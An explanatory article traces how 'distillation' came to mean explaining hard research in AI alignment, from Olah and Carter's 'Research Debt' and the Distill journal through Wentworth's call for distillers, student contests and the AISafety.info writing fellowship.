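# "Distillation" in AI alignment: the term and the AISafety.info distillation fellowship

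## What does "distillation" mean in AI alignment, and where did the word come from?

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, "distillation" means explaining difficult research so that other people can follow it. LessWrong, a discussion forum where much alignment research appears, defines it as "taking a complex subject, and making it easier to understand". Someone who mainly does this work is called a distiller, and the result, such as an article or a reading list, is also called a distillation. The usage goes back to a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about existential risk from AI, later used the term in the name of a paid writing fellowship.

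Machine learning already had the word. Knowledge distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the term standard in 2015. AI laboratories routinely use the method to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which also accuses three rival companies of using it on Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October the company was reporting, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that new methods had cut the data "distillers" harvested by roughly 90 to 99%. Those distillers are companies copying a model. (Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, which doesn't make the two vocabularies any easier to keep apart.)

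Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, a well-known alignment proposal, also includes a "distillation" step. In the amplification step, a person works with several copies of a model to answer harder questions than the person or the model could answer alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to imitate that slow combination quickly, then repeat the process. This sense of "distillation" is closely related to knowledge distillation and unrelated to writing explanations.

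### The argument of "Research Debt"

The alignment community's sense of "distillation" comes from *Research Debt*, an essay Olah and Carter published on 22 March 2017 in Distill, then a new online journal. Olah, a machine learning researcher whose blog posts explaining neural networks were very widely read, wrote most of it, and Carter illustrated it.

Olah and Carter compare research to a mountain. Each generation adds new results on top, so each newcomer has further to climb before contributing. They think much of the climb is avoidable, though academics tend to treat it as a rite of passage. They liken the problem to what programmers call "technical debt", which a team takes on when it writes software in a way that saves time now but causes trouble later. A field takes on a similar debt when it keeps producing results without going back to explain them.

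Olah and Carter divide research debt into four forms, in a passage that LessWrong later copied onto its page about distillation. The first is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and everyone who needs it has to struggle. The second is undigested ideas, which are still rough, and nobody has yet found the analogies or the way of thinking that would make them easy. The third is bad abstractions and notation. Fields often get stuck with whatever formalism came first, which is why physics calls an object with extra electrons negative. The fourth is noise. There are too many papers, most of them are hard to read, and a reader who wants a one-sentence account of a paper has to struggle through it. Olah and Carter think experts experience research debt mainly as noise.

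Only the first of the four is a complaint about writing. "Research Debt" argues that the debt is largely a failure to digest ideas, or at least to digest them in public. Some researchers have a far better version of an idea than the one in print but never share it, often because no journal would take it. Better notation and pictures would help those researchers too, since the tools that let a beginner understand an idea also let an expert think about it clearly.

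The economic part of the argument rests on "interpretive labor", a term that the anthropologist David Graeber and the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, both cited by Olah and Carter, had used earlier. It means the effort of getting an idea across, which the explainer and the audience share, so the more the explainer does, the less the audience has to do.

Olah and Carter write the total effort as a + bN, where a is the effort that goes into explaining an idea, b is the effort each person then needs to understand it, and N is the number of people. If there is only one listener, it hardly matters whether the explainer or the listener does the work. It matters a lot when the audience is large, because the explainer does the work once, while every reader has to do it separately.

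Suppose a writer spends 10 extra hours on an explanation, and this saves each reader 15 minutes. In the formula, a rises by 10 hours and b falls by a quarter of an hour. The time saved equals the extra work when 0.25 × N = 10, which is at 40 readers. With 400 readers, the writer's 10 hours save 100. In Olah and Carter's own example, over 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours, which they round up to 30.

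Olah and Carter then consider a harder case, in which a group of researchers all need to understand one another. Each person explains their own ideas once and has to understand everyone else's, so the effort per person is roughly a + b(N − 1), where a is the effort of explaining, b is the effort of understanding one colleague, and N is the size of the group. The total effort of reading therefore grows with the square of the group's size. As an illustration, if explaining your work takes 5 hours and understanding a colleague's takes 2, keeping up in a field of 20 people takes each of them 43 hours. If everyone instead spends 15 hours explaining, and this halves the reading time to 1 hour per colleague, the same 43 hours cover a field of 29. When a field grows too large for its members to keep up with everyone, they specialize, and Olah and Carter warn that the field fragments as the debt grows.

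We can't tell from this calculation how large the debt is in any real field, because Olah and Carter give no measured values for a or b. The calculation also assumes that an hour of the writer's time is worth the same as an hour of a reader's, and that the readers would otherwise have worked through the bad version. The result depends heavily on N. If a specialized paper has 15 serious readers, saving each of them 15 minutes doesn't make up for the writer's 10 extra hours, but saving each of them 40 minutes would. Even then, the writer spends the extra time and only the readers save any.

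### Why explaining is hard, and why few people do it

Olah and Carter also argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea. The explainer may need to rebuild it around a different abstraction or a new picture, not just polish it as people imagine, and this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. So they conclude that a field can't hand the job to "less skilled non-experts". Nor, they say, can it wait for one person to write the great textbook, because a single author has too little energy to rework every idea from scratch.

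Both claims rest on the authors' experience, which in Olah's case was considerable, and on some admired examples in the reference list, such as Tristan Needham's *Visual Complex Analysis*. The claims seem most plausible for undigested ideas and bad notation, where the explainer has to invent something. They may be less plausible for poor exposition, because if a few people already have a clear version of an idea in their heads, a careful outsider could perhaps learn it by asking them questions.

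Lucy Keer, who had left academic physics after writing a thesis, responded to the essay within months in *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), wishing for the same thing in physics. Keer agreed that superb explainers are probably rare, but thought "better explanations than we have currently" was a very easy target. Anyone with half-decent notes on a badly explained topic could tidy them up, put them online and do some good. Keer also thought distillers shared a temperament. They return to the same material repeatedly because they want to understand it, and they tend to disappear from an academic system that rewards whoever advances fastest.

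Olah and Carter argue that few researchers distill because explaining takes time away from getting results, and a researcher's standing depends on results. They accept that some people like their work to look difficult or want to slow down their competitors, but they doubt that this explains much, since most good researchers they know don't seem to think that way. They say plenty of people would like to distill, but an aspiring distiller has no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models. The underlying problem, they say, is that colleagues don't count a distillation as a real contribution to research. Olah had benefited from informal support for this kind of work but thought it too unreliable to build a career on.

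### The Distill journal

The journal was supposed to fix the recognition problem by making explanations count as publications, so that their writers could earn ordinary academic credit. Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and technology, announced it on 20 March 2017 in *Distill* (2017). He complained that most academic journals were stuck in the early 1900s and described a kind of article in which readers could work directly with machine learning models on the page. Distill also offered $10,000 awards for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas. In a 2018 editorial, the journal's editors still held that it served the community mainly by legitimizing unconventional research work, and they were content for it to stay small.

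*Distill Hiatus* (2021), published on 2 July, announced that the journal would take a one-year break that might become indefinite, as it has. The editors wrote that after four years they no longer believed their theory, because open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared and conservative ones were unmoved by a journal like Distill. They had also been wrong about what was holding authors back, which was mainly the effort such articles take and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they require.

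The rest of the notice describes how the work wore the editors out. They were volunteers with regular jobs, and for some early articles they gave more than 50 hours of help with diagrams and prose. They were mentoring authors whom they might then have to reject, and their help could amount to co-authorship, which conflicted with an editor's duty to judge independently. They also liked writing for the journal, but critics took this as a sign of self-promotion, so the editors held back several articles they thought readers would value. As they tired, reviews slowed down, and they began to worry that a half-hearted Distill would discourage someone else from starting a better journal. They concluded that most authors should publish on their own websites.

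By the reasoning in "Research Debt", 50 hours of editing is well worth it. If the editing saves each reader 15 minutes, it breaks even at 200 readers, and the editors describe a large readership. But the readers who benefited contributed nothing towards those hours. In the notice, the editors give up the 2017 hope that a respectable venue would draw out explanations that people were otherwise ready to write. The notice does support the 2017 claim that explaining well is about as hard as research. It offers little evidence either way about careers, because Olah and Carter had also said that distillers would need reliable employment, which a volunteer journal with a prize never offered.

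The essay's idea of research debt remained in use after the journal stopped publishing. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) discussed it and proposed "cognitive compilers", tools that would translate technical papers into more accessible forms much as a compiler translates a computer program.

### How the word reached the alignment forums

Users of LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum, label posts with tags, each of which has a short explanatory text. A user called Raemon last edited the text for the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* tag on 21 August 2020. Most of it is a quotation from "Research Debt", credited to Olah alone.

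The tag text includes the essay's four forms of debt and its complaint that everyone takes mediocre explanations for granted. It omits interpretive labor, the cost formula, and the warning about non-experts. Instead, it has a sentence or two about newcomers, who need an easier way into existing ideas before they can discover more. The forum's definition, making a complex subject easier to understand, is therefore much looser than Olah and Carter's. A student's summary of a paper would fit the forum's definition, but it would be distillation in the essay's sense only if the student had rethought something.

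Posts under the tag on the Alignment Forum show how broad the word's meaning became. "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped" is a guide to a notoriously difficult mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. "Shard Theory in Nine Theses", subtitled "a Distillation and Critical Appraisal", both explains and criticizes a theory about how trained systems acquire values. The tag also includes a reading list and a set of course summaries. Elsewhere on LessWrong, "Gathering thoughts on Distillation" uses the word to mean condensing long comment threads so that people can find out how a disagreement ended without reading the whole thread. "Research Debt" doesn't discuss this sense.

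By 2022, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, had adopted the essay's vocabulary and added the more practical argument that research benefits the world only if the right people understand it. A study of how to stop a disease from spreading may be useless if the officials who write the policy can't follow it, and the same is true of mathematics that alignment researchers could use if they understood it. Olah and Carter had worried chiefly about researchers failing to understand each other, while this argument also considered the bad decisions people make when research is poorly explained.

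### The dispute over the name

Some people who wanted more of this work didn't like the word "distillation". The argument began among readers of "Call For Distillers", a post by John Wentworth that is listed first under the distillation tag on the Alignment Forum.

The critics mainly objected to the chemical metaphor. Distilling a liquid concentrates it, and they thought alignment research was often too concentrated already. One critic said that "distilled" suggests a dense proof with hardly any English in it, whereas a learner needs an explanation of the same proof that uses diagrams and stories and approaches the idea several times from different directions. Rob Miles, the YouTube educator who started AISafety.info, doesn't try to pack as many insights per second as he can into his videos. Another critic said that the core of an idea often fits into a few sentences, but that these demand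 too large a leap from the reader, and that what was missing was closer to "dilution & blending".

"Pedagogy" was the leading candidate to replace "distillation". Its opponents wanted a word for writing good explanations and found "pedagogy" too broad, since it also covers questions such as how long a lecture should run before a break. It also doesn't readily yield words for the person and the finished piece, as "distillation" does. "Explainer" does better in this respect and had its supporters. Someone else liked "review", as in "review paper", but conceded that the word has too many related meanings. The LessWrong post *What are your favorite examples of distillation* gives a reason to keep "distillation" and "pedagogy" distinct, which is that distillation puts more weight on clarity and is more opinionated.

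Defenders of the term "distillation" answered the objection based on its chemical meaning by arguing that the word fits even when the result is longer than the original. When distilling a physics paper full of formulas, for example, the distiller removes the jargon and technical detail and keeps the main idea.

Both sides can find support in the four forms of debt. A researcher overwhelmed by noise wants each paper reduced to a sentence, which is concentration. A newcomer facing poor exposition wants examples and repetition, which make the text longer. Alignment writers use "distillation" for both jobs, though the word fits the first and is misleading for the second.

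A few readers doubted that the word described a separate activity. Researchers also work through their confusion about what they read, though they don't always write up how they did it. Someone trying to explain a result may discover that it's wrong, which is original research. One skeptic asked why alignment couldn't just use the words "writing", "teaching" and "explaining". Olah and Carter would agree with most of this, since they argued that refining an idea takes the same creativity as finding it. They concluded that people who refine ideas should have the standing of researchers and a name for their role, alongside "theoretician" and "experimentalist".

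## Who was meant to do the distilling, and what happened when people tried?

Five years after "Research Debt", John Wentworth, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, described distilling as a job that people could simply start doing. In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), he complained that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their work, and that explaining it takes even the better writers a lot of time. He had recently published a result about abstraction some two months after roughly working out the math, because a decent explanation took that long to write. He didn't think the explanation was all that good, and he still hadn't written up why the result was interesting.

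He thought the field had room for people who could work out what a colleague's math means intuitively and why it matters, and he outlined two versions of the job.

An independent distiller works alone from published research, explaining its purpose, coming up with new examples, and reducing the argument to its "key intuitive story". Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, although Miles makes YouTube videos for a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind.

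An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see work in progress. It can also speed up the research, because a good example helps the people doing the math. Wentworth gave Mark Xu as an example, since Xu had written up some of Evan Hubinger's and Paul Christiano's thinking. Wentworth believed Xu was using the role as a step toward technical research and expected many others to do the same, though he thought people who stayed in the role would get better at it.

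Both jobs require someone who can invent examples while reading a proof, find the intuition behind it, and write or draw clearly. Wentworth also wanted distillers to do most of the interpretive labor in both directions, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to work hard. An adjunct must also write quickly, without too much perfectionism.

He advised newcomers to pick some research, explain it, and show the results to a grant-maker. He said that would-be adjuncts should just ask a researcher, and that this works surprisingly well. He warned that first attempts might not be very good.

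Some readers wanted more structure than that. One thought an organization should create the jobs, since an employer could offer mentoring and security that a grant application doesn't. A chemistry student commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Call For Distillers* was excited by the idea but didn't know which research was worth distilling. Another commenter there suggested hiring technical writers from the software industry.

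Wentworth used the word very broadly. He later described "Risks from Learned Optimization", an influential 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues about trained systems that pursue goals of their own, as one of the most valuable distillations in alignment, saying it pulled together ways of thinking that many people in the field already used. He was replying to a newcomer who had written a distillation of the paper's first part. The newcomer answered that the text had been "particularly thick", with every sentence difficult on a first reading, though it got easier after some months. The paper had digested loose ideas for specialists, which is distillation in Olah and Carter's sense, but a beginner still needed someone to explain it.

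### A trial with one short proof

Later in April, Wentworth tried the division of labor on his own work. He published *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* (2022) as a mathematical argument without the usual examples and motivation, and asked someone else to write a readable version. A reader called Jacob offered $500 for one.

The argument concerns an agent that doesn't know which of many possible worlds it is in. It gives each world X a weight P(X), and the weights add up to 1. Before acting, it gets only partial information about the world. It wants a plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make and has the highest total of P(X) × u(A, X), where u(A, X) is the payoff from taking action A in world X.

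For any possible observation o, changing the planned response to o changes the payoff only in worlds where the agent would see o, so the agent can ignore all other worlds when choosing that response. The remaining terms add up to the probability of seeing o multiplied by the expected payoff given o. The agent's choice doesn't affect that probability, so the best response to o is the action with the highest expected payoff given o. The agent therefore behaves as if it were using conditional probability, even if it doesn't know the concept.

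Thomas Kwa took up the request in *Deriving conditional expected utility from pareto efficient decisions* (2022), which starts with a poker player planning what to do if an opponent raises. Only the hands in which the opponent would raise matter to that plan. If the player's intuition is that most of those are bluffs, the player should call. Kwa then works through the algebra with a second example, about choosing a restaurant from its online ratings.

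Kwa needed two or three hours to understand the math and about three days for the whole job. Wentworth spent roughly another two hours on drafts and conversations, and had estimated that explaining it from scratch would take him about a full day. On an eight-hour day, then, Kwa spent 24 hours to save Wentworth about six. That is a good trade only if the researcher's time is worth around four times as much as the distiller's, or if the distiller gets something else out of it. (Kwa had expected to learn from the attempt.)

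Kwa was unhappy with the result, which seemed wordy for a fairly obvious point, and concluded that distillers should help researchers who write less clearly than Wentworth. Kwa thought the most valuable work was probably the adjunct's job of talking to people too busy to write their ideas down at all. Topos Institute has since suggested another way to reduce the effort, by building explanations from parts that other authors can reuse.

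The bounty also required someone to judge the entries, which was why Wentworth hadn't offered one himself. He told Jacob to read the explanation and see whether the idea now made sense. Jacob spent two hours on the two posts but couldn't reach a verdict. He apologized and offered to pay if someone trustworthy vouched for Kwa's version.

### The Berkeley contest

Wentworth's call also inspired a student competition. On 13 April 2022, the effective altruism group at UC Berkeley opened its Distillation Contest to students at any university, with a deadline of 20 May. Entrants had to explain a difficult piece of alignment writing, preferably from a suggested list, to readers a few levels below its original audience.

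The organizer received 165 expressions of interest and 48 submissions, not counting duplicates and revisions. Five people working in alignment judged the entries, with two judges for each. They scored each entry on depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They could also add points for an "X-factor" that the other criteria didn't cover, and they gave an overall rating independent of the rubric.

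Some judges mark more harshly than others, so the organizer divided each score by that judge's average. A 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Both judges rated 19 entries above average, and the organizer ranked these by adding the two judges' rankings. The prizes totaled $9,000, with a first prize of $2,500, a second of $1,250, six of $500 and nine of $250. One of the $500 prizes went to an entry that had qualified through an error in the score records.

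Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won with an explanation of Wentworth's work on selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent that a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with a piece on how tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network.

By the organizer's estimate, the contest took 60 to 80 hours of their own time and about 70 hours of other people's, or around three hours per submission, not counting the students' work. The organizer thought this worthwhile if it led a few more people into AI safety careers, and there were some signs that it might. Most of the Berkeley entrants hadn't been involved with the group before, and a couple of them later joined its reading groups or social events. People running other programs asked for the winners' details to invite them to events. After following up with Wentworth, the organizer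 reported that the first-prize winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers.

This is decent evidence that a contest can find promising students cheaply, but much weaker evidence about distillation, since success was measured mainly by whether the entrants might become researchers. Nobody tested whether readers understood the original work better afterwards. The organizer, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful, and so did a couple of other people. The judges scored accessibility, but they were specialists and had to guess what a beginner would find clear. One reader of Wentworth's call had suggested a more direct check, sitting beside someone from the target audience and asking them to think aloud as they read a draft. The contest would have been a good place to try this, with its 48 drafts and pool of interested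 students.

### Teaching people to distill

That August, Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall announced a six-week course in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022). They planned a trial run from mid-September with three to five groups, each with three or four participants and a facilitator. Applicants had to already know the basics of AI safety. Wentworth had advised the organizers to rebuild an earlier version from scratch.

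Hallgren and McDougall said they weren't sure what makes a distillation great, so they set the course up as an experiment. In the first two weeks, participants would form a view of what distillations are good for and which writing techniques work. They would spend the third week learning how to understand difficult material, and the fourth and fifth mainly writing. In the last week, they would check whether their original view had held up. One applicant thought this left the writing too late and proposed a short distillation in the first week, followed by feedback and a second draft. Kwa's experience supports the applicant, since Kwa already understood the idea and still spent most of those three days explaining it.

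Distilling later became a way to train researchers. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes a small program in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave. Its leader paid four fellows $25 an hour for about 1,000 hours of work in total. Over roughly three months they produced four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers.

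The leader encouraged the explainers partly because the field lacks good ones, and partly because writing them helps the fellows. Fellows starting a project are already reading unfamiliar papers, and explaining those papers shows them what they don't yet understand. It also gives them practice for writing up their own results later. The leader accepted that a good explainer takes a long time and may leave less time for new results, but thought the explainers had been worthwhile so far, while admitting that this might be a mistake.

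### Is distilling separate from research?

Kwa's work on the short proof supports the readers who doubted that distilling is a separate activity. Wentworth had written about an agent making many decisions, and Kwa asked why one decision wouldn't be enough. Wentworth answered, then conceded that the explanation "wasn't very good" and tried again.

The new answer was that an observer watching a single decision can't tell whether the agent cares about the world or only about what it sees, but many decisions, each based on different information, narrow the possibilities. In Kwa's illustration, an agent picks the highest-rated restaurants when it uses one review site and the lowest-rated when it uses another. Someone could explain away one oddity like this, but with enough of them, there may be no feature of the restaurants that the agent consistently pursues. Wentworth hadn't yet found an example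 to prove the point, so Kwa proposed one, and Wentworth agreed with the gist of it. A section of the finished distillation grew out of this exchange and goes further than the original post.

*The benefits of distillation in research* adds that distillation helps researchers find ideas faster, so they can look at a problem from more angles, one of which may make it solvable.

A mathematician who commented had a more practical worry about leaving the explaining to someone else. The commenter worked in both arithmetic geometry, where authors must explain their work, and enumerative geometry, where poor and incomplete explanations are normal. The looser standard sometimes let people move faster, but the commenter was still skeptical of expecting less explanation from researchers.

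The reply was that people have different strengths, even if research and distilling overlap. One commenter thought that quite a few people who want to do alignment research wouldn't be very effective at it, and that many of them might contribute more as distillers. This seems to conflict with Olah and Carter's warning that distilling takes deep expertise. But the Dovetail leader's experience gives it some support, since they saw no real correlation between doing good research and communicating it well. If that's right, some weaker researchers will be good explainers, but being weaker at research doesn't make someone better at explaining. Distillers still have to understand the material, and Kwa needed a good deal of prior math to do that in an afternoon.

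### Could a distillation look like plagiarism?

Another commenter, who had rewritten a chapter of the *Handbook of the Biology of Aging* for a blog, warned that distillers might damage their reputations. The commenter had used livelier language and more examples, and had credited the original author with both the ideas and the structure, but feared that academics consider copying ideas plagiarism even when the wording is new. Academics have accepted forms for responding to someone else's work, such as book reviews and literature reviews. A rewrite of a single source isn't one of them, so it can look like laziness or theft even with full credit. The commenter advised distillers to be extremely careful and to consider keeping their work private.

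Someone who claimed to know academics well found this hard to believe. They said researchers generally like it when people try to understand their work, and that a sentence at the top naming and linking to the source would nearly always be enough.

The first commenter had already raised the idea on a Reddit forum for academics. Respondents heavily downvoted it, and several said that it would be stealing and that anyone considering it was unfit to be a graduate student. The commenter had originally said they planned to "publish" the piece, which many took to mean in a journal, but reported that clarifying this didn't change the general reaction.

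That is one thread on one forum, where strangers were reacting to a plan. People who write difficult alignment posts have often been keen to have them explained. Wentworth asked for help and then read Kwa's drafts, and Kwa credited the original post's author in the first line. So a clear credit is probably enough on LessWrong, and the warning matters more to someone who wants an academic career. In either case, it would take a distiller little effort to check with the original author first, as the commenter later suggested.

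### Why many of the results disappointed

The most serious criticism, which Wentworth agreed with, came in late May 2022, just after the Berkeley deadline. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022) compared four ways of getting better explanations: encouraging people, paying them, mentoring them, and studying explanation as a science. The call and the contest relied on encouragement and money, which work if plenty of people can already explain things well and only need motivation. The post argued that almost nobody could do it reliably and that it was hard to learn alone, so the likely outcome was "a bunch of mediocre explanations".

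Mentoring is a serious response to the difficulty, but it reaches few people, and the mentor's know-how tends to stay with the mentor. The author therefore wanted people to work out what makes explanations succeed and make that teachable. The author compared this to writing mathematical proofs, which bright high school students do terribly until they take a course.

Wentworth replied that his call had taken little effort to write but hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. He was more hopeful about funding, because even if great explainers are rare, a funder should find them unusually easy to spot from their published work. Jacob's unjudged bounty suggests that this isn't always so easy. Wentworth also warned that readers can wrongly think they have understood, and suggested checking by using the new understanding for something. Another commenter said that most distillations on the forum, including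 many of their own, had taught the writer something but were "completely useless for most other people".

LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2022 finished in February 2024. In a comment for it, Raymond Arnold (Raemon), a member of the LessWrong team, described a wave of distillation projects after Wentworth's post, though he wasn't sure how far the post had caused it. He thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and he had started to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. He considered it reasonable for beginners to write distillations to learn, and thought he had sometimes recommended it himself. But he said most beginners weren't skilled yet, and their combined output had made good distillations harder to find.

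This is one reader's impression, and Arnold didn't count or grade anything, but it matches what the critics had predicted almost two years earlier. It also means that some of the effort to reduce research debt had increased it by adding noise.

Arnold didn't blame Wentworth, who had listed the skills a distiller needs and had called for distillers rather than distillations. Contests and training programs produced distillations without necessarily producing skilled distillers. That defense is fair, but Wentworth did tell beginners to choose some research and start writing. When LessWrong's moderators featured his post, they recommended distilling as a way for newcomers to start contributing to alignment. Many newcomers followed that advice and published what they wrote.

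## How did the AISafety.info distillation fellowship work?

In 2023, AISafety.info paid writers for three months at a time to work as distillers. This was a small-scale version of what one reader of "Call For Distillers" had wanted, which was for an organization to create jobs for distillers, with mentoring and some security.

AISafety.info, also called Stampy, is an interactive FAQ that Rob Miles started. Volunteers worked on it for about three years before it could pay any writers. Its page *What is this site about?* limits the subject mainly to future systems that could outsmart people and cause human extinction by acting in ways nobody intended. This focus excludes smaller risks and cases where someone orders an AI to do harm. The writers try to present the views of AI safety researchers in general, including the major positions where researchers disagree, and they don't campaign for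 any particular policy.

### The problem with FAQs

*AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, AISafety.info's February 2023 announcement, criticized most FAQs as either too long for readers to find their question or too short to include it. The organizers' solution was to write a very long FAQ but initially show visitors only a few example questions. Clicking on one opens the answer and adds related questions to the page, so readers can keep exploring without opening many browser tabs. Readers with a specific question can use a search box, which uses a language model to match questions by meaning as well as wording. If no answer exists, they can ask the editors to write one.

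When the team asked for feedback that October, in AISafety.info's *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, one reader complained that closing an expanding question didn't close the ones it had opened. The page filled up, and the reader couldn't tell which question had led to which. This discouraged them from reading everything under a topic, which the design was supposed to encourage. A team member agreed that it was confusing and said they already planned to change it.

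The first of the organizers' two main reasons for the project was that sending a newcomer to the right material takes a lot of hard-to-find knowledge. With a good enough site, anyone could send the same link to a friend who had barely heard of AI risk, a skeptic with objections, or a student hoping to do research. The organizers expected this to save people time, bring more people into the field, and eventually speed up progress on the problem.

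The second reason was that writing answers could help people get into research. Writers would learn alongside other people, get feedback, and know that a large audience would read the result. A commenter asked whether two earlier contests for AI safety arguments and public materials had inspired the fellowship. An organizer said no and added that those contests had lacked a clear outlet for what people wrote, whereas AISafety.info already had a site that needed content.

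The team also considered how the project might do harm. In a 2023 funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, they wrote that common views in AI safety might be wrong or might influence readers in unintended ways. For example, a reader might become convinced that AI will be very powerful but not that it's hard to align. Clearer writing wouldn't necessarily prevent these harms, since it could also spread mistaken ideas.

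### The first fellowship

According to the announcement, up to five fellows would each receive $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. They would turn material from around the field into answers that summarized the main ideas and linked to fuller sources. On a 40-hour week, the pay comes to about $14 an hour, a little over half of what the Dovetail fellowship later paid.

People applied for the fellowship by doing some of its work. They joined Miles's server on Discord, a group-chat platform, and had until 6 March to write new answers or improve existing ones, and to give and receive feedback. They then submitted a form showing what they had contributed. The organizers wanted people who consistently produced good content and gave other writers great feedback. They also looked for creative help with the project as a whole, such as discussing the editorial guidelines, organizing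 group work sessions, or helping other applicants get started.

This is a better test than Wentworth's suggestion of showing finished distillations to a grant-maker, because the organizers could see how an applicant responded to criticism and whether their comments improved anyone else's draft. But applicants did this work unpaid, with no guarantee of a place, so the process favored people with time to spare. The organizers offered to take it into account if an applicant had less time.

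### Measuring helpfulness with EigenKarma

The organizers judged feedback partly with a scoring system called EigenKarma. Writers could react to a helpful comment on Discord with a stamp, which worked as an upvote.

On most websites, a person's score is the total of everyone's upvotes, so someone with enough friends or fake accounts can raise it. *EigenKarma*, a post from early 2023 about the prototype, describes a system that instead gives each user a personal network of trust, built from the upvotes they have given. If you upvote someone, you trust them slightly more, and you also come to trust the people they have upvoted, though less strongly. The same person can therefore have a high score for one user and a low score for another.

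In a simplified example with invented numbers, a reviewer has given ten stamps, six to Ben and four to Chloe, so the reviewer's trust in them is 0.6 and 0.4. Ben has given half of his stamps to Dana, and Chloe has given her a quarter of hers. The reviewer's secondhand trust in Dana is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. If the system halves secondhand trust, Dana's score for the reviewer is 0.2. Another applicant with 50 stamps, all from friends, would score 0 if neither the reviewer nor anyone in the reviewer's network had given stamps to those friends.

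A mathematician who commented on the post worried about gatekeeping, because nobody trusts a newcomer yet and so nobody sees their work. This was probably less serious for the fellowship, where applicants worked on the same server as the people choosing them and could earn stamps directly. The mathematician also asked about privacy and was told that anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted. An applicant could have used this to find out whose approval counted most with a reviewer. The organizers didn't explain whose network they would use or how much weight the score would carry.

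### The second fellowship and the write-a-thons

The second fellowship ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023. AISafety.info offered at least five places at the same pay, and part-time fellowships were probably available too. By then, Steven Kaas was leading the fellows and developing ways to keep the answers accurate and engaging. The funding application listed Miles as quality control manager and credited a community manager known as plex with holding the project together. It described the content team as five to ten people working remotely.

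For this round, the organizers fit most of the trial into a weekend. They held a write-a-thon on 16–18 June with Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and chose fellows mainly through it. People who were busy that weekend could write during any three consecutive days beforehand, and members of the first fellowship could reapply without taking part. The best four entries would win $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one other serious entry, chosen at random, would win $200.

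According to AISafety.info's guide for participants, applicants had to rank the people who had been most useful in editing their articles and say whom they would most like to work with. Someone who had helped others enough could apply with a single article, or none at all. The rankings are cruder than EigenKarma but easier to interpret, because they come from the writers who received the help.

Applications closed on 22 June, and the organizers tentatively planned to decide by 29 June. That would have given successful applicants four days' notice before starting three months of full-time work.

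A second write-a-thon followed on 25–28 August. Siao (2023) told newcomers in the announcement, *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon*, that they didn't need much technical knowledge because some questions were for readers who had never heard of AI safety. Olah and Carter had warned against leaving explanation to people without expertise. The organizers could partly avoid that problem by giving beginners the basic questions and having others edit their answers, although beginners can't always tell which questions are basic.

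For the third event, on 6–9 October, AISafety.info (2023) kept the four main prizes but gave the remaining $200 to the participant who was most helpful to others, rather than to one chosen at random. Contributions at both events counted toward applications for future fellowships.

### From a question to a published answer

The first group of fellows listed 26 new answers in their second monthly update, which covered April 2023. Some addressed common objections, such as "Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?", and others explained research terms. One of the harder questions on AISafety.info's list was "What is shard theory?", which is about a theory of AI values that one of the Alignment Forum distillations also explains.

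A question like this could come from the editors' own list or from a reader. In their first monthly update, the AISafety.info fellows invited readers to type any question, however basic or advanced, into the search box and request an answer if they couldn't find a clear one. The question then needed a shared Google document. Before answering it, a write-a-thon participant checked that nobody else had claimed the document, then added a comment claiming it. If there was only an old, neglected draft, they could move it below a line marked "Scratchpad" and start again.

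Writers usually produced a few paragraphs with links to outside sources. The June guide allowed them to have a language model write the first draft if they marked it, took responsibility for anything the model made up, and knew the subject well enough to notice when it did. The last condition makes sense, but beginners, who most needed the help, were the least able to use a model safely. A beginner asked to explain shard theory, for example, couldn't easily tell a plausible invention from the real theory.

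Next, the writer opened a Discord thread and tagged the people who had volunteered to give feedback. These readers commented on the document and suggested changes, but the main author normally had the final say during a write-a-thon. Once an answer had received a lot of feedback and the author was highly confident in it, they tagged a reviewer, which was the usual way to get it onto the live site. Most write-a-thon articles weren't expected to get that far by the end of the weekend. The editors could still change an answer after accepting it, and anyone reading the live page could click an edit button to open the document and comment.

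*How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, a short live answer on AISafety.info, shows what this kind of writing tends to keep and leave out. It explains that the site's chatbot searches a collection of AI safety sources for relevant passages, gives them to a language model to summarize, and displays the summary with links. It puts the engineering term for this, "retrieval-augmented generation", in a footnote and links to a longer post for the finer details. It also warns that the chatbot sometimes invents things and advises readers to check its sources. The short version is enough for someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot, though someone who wants to build one has to follow the link.

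Cutting doesn't always work so well. When the site asked for feedback in October, a reader who wasn't an AI expert got stuck almost immediately in the first section, which was for people new to AI safety. The text said that AI systems had grown "increasingly capable" and might soon reach superhuman skill in many areas. The reader asked what kind of systems these were, what they were capable of, and how they would become superhuman.

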